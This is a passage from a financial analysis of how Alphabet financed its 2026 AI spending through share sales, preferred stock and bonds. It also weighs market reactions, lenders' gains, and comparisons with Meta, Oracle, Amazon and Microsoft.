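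Some of the selling was probably hedging. Funds that buy convertible stock often borrow ordinary shares and sell them to reduce their losses if the share price falls. Parameter reported that Alphabet's preferred stock moved by about 70 cents for each dollar change in the price of the underlying shares. If hedging funds bought half of the $16.75 billion on offer, they would have sold almost $6 billion of ordinary shares. The banks that sold Alphabet its capped calls also had to hedge, and Alphabet warned that their trades could push the share price up or soften a fall.

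Finally, a 3.9% fall in one day is unusual for a large technology stock but not extraordinary. Such stocks commonly have a volatility of 30% a year, which means their prices typically move by about 1.9% a day. Alphabet's shares rose by nearly 4% on 15 July, the day Warren Buffett discussed the company on television (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Buffett says AI giants are ‘playing a game they don’t want to’*). That rise added about as much value as the share sale had supposedly destroyed, even though Buffett gave no new figures for Alphabet's business.

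One day's price change isn't enough to separate these causes, because investors learned about the sale, its size, Berkshire's price and the ATM program all at once. A 3.9% fall caused by spending alone would look the same as a fall of 2% for spending, 1% for doubts about the share price and 0.9% for the market. The partial recovery by 10 June is consistent with hedging having pushed the price down for a few days, but the later drop to $347 shows how easily other news could outweigh that effect.

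### A normal fall for an unusually small sale

Alphabet's 3.9% fall on 2 June appears typical for a share offering. Asquith and Mullins studied 531 offerings by listed American companies between 1963 and 1981, and found an average fall of about 3% for industrial companies. However, they subtracted the movement of the whole market, and the 3.9% figure is not adjusted in this way. If the market fell by 1% that day, for example, Alphabet fell only about 2.9% relative to the market.

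Alphabet, however, lost market value equal to 219% of the money it planned to raise, compared with about 31% for the industrial companies in that study. At the historical rate, an $80 billion sale would have cost Alphabet's shareholders about $25 billion, or $2 a share. Asquith and Mullins also found that larger offerings led to larger falls, and Alphabet was selling shares worth less than 2% of the company, compared with roughly a tenth for the companies in their sample.

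This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to something besides the sale of stock, such as the prospect of more spending. But the sale could still be the cause, because if managers reveal that they think their shares are 4% too expensive, every share should fall by 4%, whether the company is selling a tenth of its stock or a hundredth.

### What the lenders gained

New equity can make existing lenders richer at the shareholders' expense. Suppose a company owes a lender $105 in a year, when the company is equally likely to be worth $300 or $80. The lender will get either $105 or $80, an average of $92.50. If the company sells $20 of new shares and keeps the cash, it will be worth $320 or $100 instead. The lender will then get $105 or $100, an average of $102.50.

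The lender has gained $10 without paying anything. The new shareholders won't pay more for their shares than they are worth, so the old shareholders bear the loss. (The example ignores interest and the extra return investors want for taking risks.) So if a company's bond prices rose just as its shares fell, that would suggest a share sale had moved value from shareholders to lenders.

Alphabet's lenders must have gained little from the share sale. In February the company paid an average of about 0.6 percentage points more on its dollar bonds than the US government paid to borrow. If the share sale had made all of Alphabet's roughly $100 billion of debt as safe as government bonds, its value might have risen by about 6%, or $6 billion. That would be only 3% of what shareholders lost on 2 June, and the lenders' actual gain was surely smaller.

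Lenders were keen on Alphabet that week. The company entered the US municipal bond market for the first time, as the financial intermediary in a California energy deal of about $1 billion. According to *Google-affiliated prepaid energy bonds triggered a buying frenzy among municipal bond traders* (2026), demand was strong and the spreads on the bonds narrowed further once trading began. The share sale may have helped, but novelty could explain the demand just as well, because municipal bond buyers had never had a chance to lend to Alphabet before.

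Another measure of lenders' confidence is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. In July, insuring $10 million of debt for five years cost between $57,000 and $78,000 a year for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. For Oracle it cost $203,000. Lenders saw little danger that Alphabet would default, but they were similarly confident in Amazon and Meta, which hadn't made a $50 billion share sale. More equity also doesn't reassure lenders for long if it comes with more spending. The Next Web reported that Alphabet's larger budget helped set off a fall in technology bonds in July.

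The preferred stock did reasonably well at first. On 9 June both series traded at about $50.70, 1.4% above their issue price of $50. The ordinary shares gained more, as expected, since the preferred stock moves only about 70% as much. Its buyers were behaving more like cautious shareholders than lenders. Parameter reported that Michael Youngworth of BofA Securities described such stock to investors as "yield-enhanced common stock".

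### Critics and defenders

Semafor said investors had taken the dilution "in stride", presumably because Berkshire's presence reassured them. Its larger complaint was that shareholders bear the final risk of any grand corporate project and that technology companies were increasingly making them pay for such projects. It argued that even if the AI spending succeeds, the companies will divide the profits among more shares, and expensive stock awards for AI researchers will increase the number of shares further.

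MarketWatch objected that Alphabet would rather have shareholders pay than use its existing cash, according to a summary in Alpha Spread's *Alphabet plans $80 billion stock sale to fund AI infrastructure*. Michael Field of Morningstar told MoneyWeek that Alphabet was reversing a long-held policy of buying back stock. A company should return cash when it has few good uses for it and raise cash when it has many, so neither point makes the sale a mistake. The reversal casts more doubt on the earlier buybacks, because the case for them depended on Alphabet not needing the money soon.

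Paying a dividend while selling shares is harder to defend. Alphabet had just raised the dividend to 22 cents a share, and investors who bought ordinary shares in the June sale received the 15 June payment, so Alphabet returned about $19 million of their money within two weeks. The dividend costs about $10 billion a year, and raising that much by selling shares costs roughly $200 million in fees and discounts. Suspending the dividend would have avoided this cost, but investors often read a dividend cut as a sign of trouble, and a fall of even 0.1% in Alphabet's share price would have cost shareholders over $4 billion.

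Nathanson worried about cash. He expected Alphabet to generate $214 billion of operating cash flow in 2026, which would leave only about $19 billion after capex and dividends. Even that forecast was too optimistic, because Alphabet would need nearly $87 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter to reach it, far above its record.

Defenders of the sale mostly replied that it was small and the opportunity large. Morningstar called the fall in the shares an overreaction and put the effective dilution at less than 1%. That estimate excluded the part of the ATM program meant for taxes and accounted for the capped calls. It was fair for the sale as first announced, but the enlargement pushed the figure slightly above 1%. Morningstar also took the sale as a sign that Alphabet was becoming more confident in the returns on its AI investments. Morningstar and Nathanson both expected more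 spending but disagreed about whether shareholders should welcome it.

James Ashworth, who helps manage the Brunner Trust, told MoneyWeek that Alphabet had an advantage because it made its own chips and AI models and could reach customers through Search, Android and Chrome. The trust had 5.5% of its portfolio in Alphabet, so he had an interest in being right. Litman (2026), writing for the research firm Altimetry, argued that investors were punishing the company for doing more of what had worked for years. But Alphabet built that record with far smaller budgets, so it is limited evidence of what spending $200 billion or $300 billion a year will earn.

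### What Buffett said about the purchase

Berkshire offered no explanation in Alphabet's June announcement. Buffett, Berkshire's chairman, told CNBC (2026) on 15 July that he had initiated the investment. Greg Abel, who became chief executive in January, had the final say.

Buffett considered a business good if it could earn returns on capital well above government bond yields for a long time. He thought, based on its record, that Alphabet was more likely to be a winner than 90% or 95% of what Wall Street sells, and admitted he had been wrong to pass it over earlier. But he said he liked at least four or five of Berkshire's other businesses better. He said the "real question" was the hundreds of billions that Google and its competitors were spending, and that some of these companies were "playing a game they don't want to play".

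In the CNBC excerpts, Buffett described technology companies' heavy spending as something they had no choice about, and as a reason to ask whether they would keep earning high returns. Osmonbekov concluded that this spending had finally attracted Buffett because it made the companies resemble the railroads and utilities he understood, but the excerpts don't quite support that. The interviewer suggested the idea, and Buffett answered mainly by talking about games he didn't understand.

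He gave reasons for owning Alphabet, but in those excerpts he didn't explain why Berkshire bought new shares from the company instead of existing ones on the exchange. Convenience is a likely reason, because buying $10 billion of stock on the exchange takes time and can push up the price. Berkshire's holding grew from 57.8 million shares at the end of March to 106.0 million at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Says $10 Billion Share Placement to Berkshire Affiliate Will Support AI* (2026). The June deal supplied 28.6 million of the added shares, so Berkshire must also have bought nearly 20 million from other shareholders during the quarter. It could easily afford to, since it still had $359 billion in cash and Treasury bills at the end of June.

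## Did the share sale replace borrowing?

Alphabet sold about $45 billion of bonds in the six months after its June share sale, almost as much as the $51 billion it had sold in the five months before. The new equity may have replaced some borrowing, but most of it seems to have added to Alphabet's cash reserve. The share sale did not make borrowing cheaper than it had been in February, although borrowing might have cost even more without it.

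### A nervous July, then $25 billion in one day

The Next Web reported that technology bonds fell in July, partly because Alphabet had raised its capital spending forecast again. Investors demanded a wider spread on a SpaceX bond and showed little enthusiasm for a Meta data center deal.

Alphabet still borrowed after the share sale. In August it sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in one day, in ten parts due in two to 40 years. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, and only Oracle and Amazon had drawn more for an AI-related bond sale in 2026. The peak slightly overstates final demand, because banks start with a generous yield and reduce it as orders arrive, and some investors then drop out.

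Alphabet attracted investors partly by initially offering up to 0.4 percentage points of extra yield, known as a new-issue concession. By the end, it had cut the longest bond's spread over Treasuries (US government bonds) by 0.25 points, to 1.3 points. If that bond started with the full concession, about 0.15 points remained, which would cost $37.5 million a year on $25 billion.

The 40-year bonds can be compared fairly directly with those sold in February, when Alphabet paid 0.95 points above Treasuries for the same maturity. The spread had therefore widened by 0.35 points, even though Alphabet had raised $50 billion of equity in between. The ten-year coupon rose by 0.65 points, to 5.45%. If the ten-year spread widened by as much as the 40-year one, a change in lenders' attitude to Alphabet and its industry explains a little over half of that increase, and higher Treasury yields explain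 the rest. The May bonds can't be compared in this way because none were in US dollars.

Alphabet also told investors through its banks that it now planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. If future sales are about as large as those of February and August, it will borrow about $45 billion a year in dollars alone. This schedule makes it unlikely that Alphabet sold shares to move away from debt.

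### Three more sales in November

Alphabet sold bonds in four more currencies in November, after its worst day on the stock market. Its €6 billion sale on 2 November had seven parts, maturing in two to 19 years, and attracted more than €17 billion of orders (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*).

Ten days later Alphabet had priced its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, worth roughly US$4 billion to US$5 billion. (AsiaOne's total of about $6.4 billion appears to be in Singapore dollars.) EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) lists ten-year yields of 5.20% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.40% in Singapore dollars. The Hong Kong yield is more useful for comparison with US borrowing because Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar. Alphabet paid a quarter of a percentage point less there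 than on its ten-year US bonds in August, with little currency risk as long as the link holds.

On 19 November Alphabet sold C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) of bonds in Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). The banks charged about 0.5% of the money raised, compared with almost 1% for the June share sale, where Alphabet also had to offer the shares at a discount.

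| Sale | Amount | Orders as a multiple of the amount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, US dollars | $20 billion | Over 5 | 0.95 points above Treasuries for 40 years |
| May, euros | €9 billion | – | Coupons of 3.20–4.80% |
| August, US dollars | $25 billion | 4.6 at the peak | 1.30 points above Treasuries for 40 years |
| November, euros | €6 billion | Over 2.8 | – |
| November, Hong Kong and Singapore dollars | About $4–5 billion | – | Yields of 2.50–5.20% |
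| November, Canadian dollars | C$6 billion | – | – |

Investors seem to have ordered fewer bonds for each one on offer as the year went on, though investors in different currencies pad their orders by different amounts. Existing lenders had also lost money. Kitson reported that a 4.1% dollar bond due in 2031 was trading at 95.43 per 100 of face value in early November, a yield of about 5.3%, more than a percentage point above the coupon. Alphabet still raised about $15 billion in three weeks.

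### Selling shares a little at a time

Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, presumably all under the ATM program. At roughly $350 a share, that comes to about 35 million shares, or 0.3% of the company. The $350 is an estimate based on the fall in Alphabet's shares in October, which Kitson put at almost 19%. They ended that month somewhere near $285, which implies a price of about $350 at the end of the third quarter. They had traded at about the same level in late June.

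At the end of September, $27.6 billion of the $40 billion was still available. Alphabet would have to sell another $17.6 billion in the last three months of the year to reach the $30 billion it expected to need for employees' taxes in 2026. It has not yet reported how much it sold in those three months.

The lower share price matters less here than in an ordinary share sale. For an employee with 100 vesting shares and a 36% tax rate, the tax falls from $12,600 at $350 a share to $10,440 at $290, but Alphabet recovers it by selling 36 shares either way. A falling share price therefore reduces the money Alphabet raises without increasing dilution, as long as Alphabet sells only to cover taxes and at about the price on the vesting date. The $30 billion estimate dates from early June, when the shares were worth far more, and it now looks even more likely to be too high.

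### Sixty-one percent debt

Alphabet issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of notes in other currencies in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). That is about $30 billion more than it had sold by the end of May. The August sale accounts for $25 billion of the increase, so Alphabet appears to have sold another $4 billion or $5 billion in foreign currencies during the summer.

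| Billions of dollars | January–May | June–September | November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other notes | 51 | 30 | 15 | 96 |
| Shares, including preferred stock | 0 | 62 | Not yet reported | 62 |
| Total | 51 | 92 | 15 | 158 |

Debt therefore made up about 61% of the money Alphabet is known to have raised by the end of November, and equity 39%. If Alphabet sells another $17.6 billion of shares for taxes by the end of December, equity's portion will rise to about 45%. The table doesn't subtract old debt that Alphabet repaid.

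In 2025 Alphabet sold about $38 billion of bonds and no shares. In 2026 it borrowed two and a half times as much while also selling shares.

Borrowing grew even more if leases are counted. Alphabet added $45 billion of future leases in the third quarter. If the payments are spread over 20 years and discounted at 5%, they are worth about $28 billion today, nearly as much as the $28.7 billion of notes that Rijo reported for the same quarter.

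### What did the June money change?

No one can observe how much Alphabet would have borrowed without the share sale, but the pace of its bond sales allows a rough estimate. It sold about $10 billion of bonds per month before June and $7.5 billion per month afterward. At the earlier pace, it would have sold about $16 billion more by the end of November. By this estimate, only about a quarter of the $61 billion it raised from shareholders, after paying for the capped calls, replaced bonds.

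Bond sales come in bursts, so choosing different months would change the estimate. Alphabet also spent more in the second half of the year, and without the money from the June share sale it might have borrowed faster than before. The true figure could easily be half rather than a quarter.

The next table estimates Alphabet's position at the end of 2026. It starts from the $57 billion of cash Alphabet would have had if it had raised nothing after May, and adds what it has raised since. It leaves out its shares in other companies, repayments of old debt and any sales under the ATM program after September.

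| Billions of dollars, end of 2026 | Cash | Debt | Cash minus debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alphabet actually did | 162 | 145 | 17 |
| The same bonds, but no new shares | 101 | 145 | −44 |
| Bonds instead of the new shares | 162 | 206 | −44 |

If Alphabet had sold the same bonds but no shares (the middle row), it could have paid every bill in 2026 and still finished the year with about $100 billion. Its net debt of $44 billion would have been less than 0.3 times its yearly EBITDA, well below the 1x at which S&P might lower its rating. So in 2026 the equity added to Alphabet's safety margin. Its main use, if it has one, comes in 2027.

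Lenders could already see that margin in August. The Next Web reported that investors put Alphabet's net cash at about $49 billion when it sold the $25 billion of bonds, almost exactly what it had kept from the June sale. Without the new shares, its cash and debt would have been about equal. That would still have been an unusually strong position for a borrower, but technology bond prices had just fallen, and the extra cash may have reassured some lenders.

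The share sale probably had little effect on Alphabet's interest bill. If its bonds would have had to pay another 0.1 percentage points without the equity, the sale saves $45 million a year on the $45 billion of bonds Alphabet has sold since June. New shareholders expect to earn billions, so cheaper borrowing can't have been the main benefit of the sale.

### A good price in hindsight

Alphabet sold Class A shares to the public at $355.20 in June. They closed at $324.89 on 28 October, just before the third-quarter results, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). They traded at $293.09 that evening, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), and closed at $283.82 the next day, EconoTimes reported.

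Alphabet raised $30.7 billion in June by selling 87.1 million ordinary shares. The table shows how many shares it would have had to sell at later prices to raise the same amount. The figures are calculated as if all the shares were Class A, and they leave out the discount that a new sale would require.

| Class A price | Shares needed, millions | Extra shares, millions |
|---|---|---|
| $324.89, close on 28 October | 94.5 | 7.4 |
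| $293.09, after hours on 28 October | 104.7 | 17.6 |
| $283.82, close on 29 October | 108.2 | 21.1 |
| $288, around 10 November | 106.6 | 19.5 |
| $300, after a partial recovery in November | 102.3 | 15.2 |

At the after-hours price, Alphabet would have had to sell 17.6 million more shares, a fifth more than it did. Those extra shares equal 0.14% of the company, so the timing helped existing shareholders slightly. It also helped with the preferred stock, whose holders bear any loss below $355.11.

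The fall in Alphabet's share price from $355 to $293 doesn't show that its managers saw it coming. A share with a typical volatility of 30% a year can easily move by nearly 20% over five months by chance. If investors expect the share to return 10% a year, a fall at least as large as Alphabet's will happen about 13% of the time. Many companies sell shares every year, so some will sell before a fall like this without having foreseen it.

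The reasons for the fall also make it less likely that managers foresaw it. More than half of the drop from June to 29 October came on the day after the results. Google Search revenue had grown by only 12% in the third quarter, after 17% in the second, and analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut. The third quarter hadn't started at the time of the sale in early June. Managers did know more than investors about Alphabet's spending, since they announced a larger budget seven weeks after the sale, and weak cash flow was part of the bad news in October. This is the best argument that they foresaw the fall, but spending explains only part of it.

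Alphabet's later behavior is stronger evidence. It could have sold up to $40 billion of shares under the ATM program from late July, but it had sold only $12.4 billion by the end of September. Managers who expected the shares to lose a fifth of their value in October would have been tempted to sell much more while the price was still around $350, though they might have held back for fear of lawsuits or because they had told investors that the program was mostly for taxes. Alphabet also made its June sale when the price was 13% below its high of the previous twelve months.

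### How the other big spenders paid

Meta followed Alphabet in October with a larger plan totaling $97.5 billion, but most of that money is further off than Alphabet's was.

Meta priced $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each and 250 million interests in preferred stock at $50 each, worth $12.5 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). Meta's preferred stock closely resembles Alphabet's. Both must convert into ordinary shares, and both companies divided each preferred share into twentieths.

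Meta is selling its ordinary shares differently, through a forward sale. Banks borrow existing Meta shares and sell them to investors now. Meta receives about $24.9 billion only when it gives the banks new shares later, by 19 November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). A forward sale lets a company roughly fix the price of its shares before it needs the cash. Alphabet took its cash at once, although it had no urgent use for it either.

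The remaining $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). Meta had not agreed terms for those sales and did not expect them to start before 2027, according to *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Billions of dollars | Headline total | Cash at or soon after the sale | Still to come, at most |
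|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June | 90 | 50 | 40, of which it had sold 12 by September |
| Meta, October | 97.5 | 12.5 | 85 |
| Oracle, plan for 2026 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

Oracle has the clearest need for equity because its credit rating is by far the weakest of the five. It could still borrow, as lenders had placed enormous orders for its bonds earlier in the year. But each new bond brought it closer to the grades at which many funds are no longer allowed to lend, and it had also promised to pay rent on a huge number of data centers. Selling shares helped slow its move toward those grades.

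Microsoft, by contrast, had little reason to ask shareholders for money. It has the highest possible credit rating, and it was the only major technology company whose business still generated more cash than it spent in the latest quarter, Kitson reported.

Amazon is the most awkward comparison for Alphabet because it has a lower credit rating and was no longer generating spare cash, yet it paid for its spending with bonds, including $25 billion in the summer. Semafor had reported hints of an Amazon share sale, but Reuters' November account of big technology companies raising equity, carried by BNN Bloomberg, mentions only Meta and Alphabet. If Amazon could do without new shares in 2026, Alphabet could have too.

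Meta is harder to classify. It forecast capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). That is well below Alphabet's budget, but Meta has no large cloud business whose customers have signed contracts to pay for the equipment. It had also moved some borrowing into separate data center projects, which pay for a building with debt and then lease it to Meta. S&P cut the outlook on Meta's rating to negative because of its AI spending, according to a 3 November report on TechCentral.ie. The new equity evidently didn't prevent this. Meta could still have borrowed more, but further borrowing was increasingly likely to lead to a downgrade.

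The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom indicated, without committing, that they might together buy up to $5 billion of Meta's new securities. Berkshire's $10 billion investment in Alphabet was a better sign of confidence, because Berkshire doesn't sell chips to Alphabet.

The five companies' use of equity doesn't follow their credit ratings or their share prices. Oracle had the weakest rating and needed equity, but Alphabet had the second-strongest and sold far more. Relative to expected profit, Amazon's shares were more expensive than Alphabet's in June, and Meta's were much cheaper. If expensive shares were the main reason to sell, Amazon should have sold first and Meta last.
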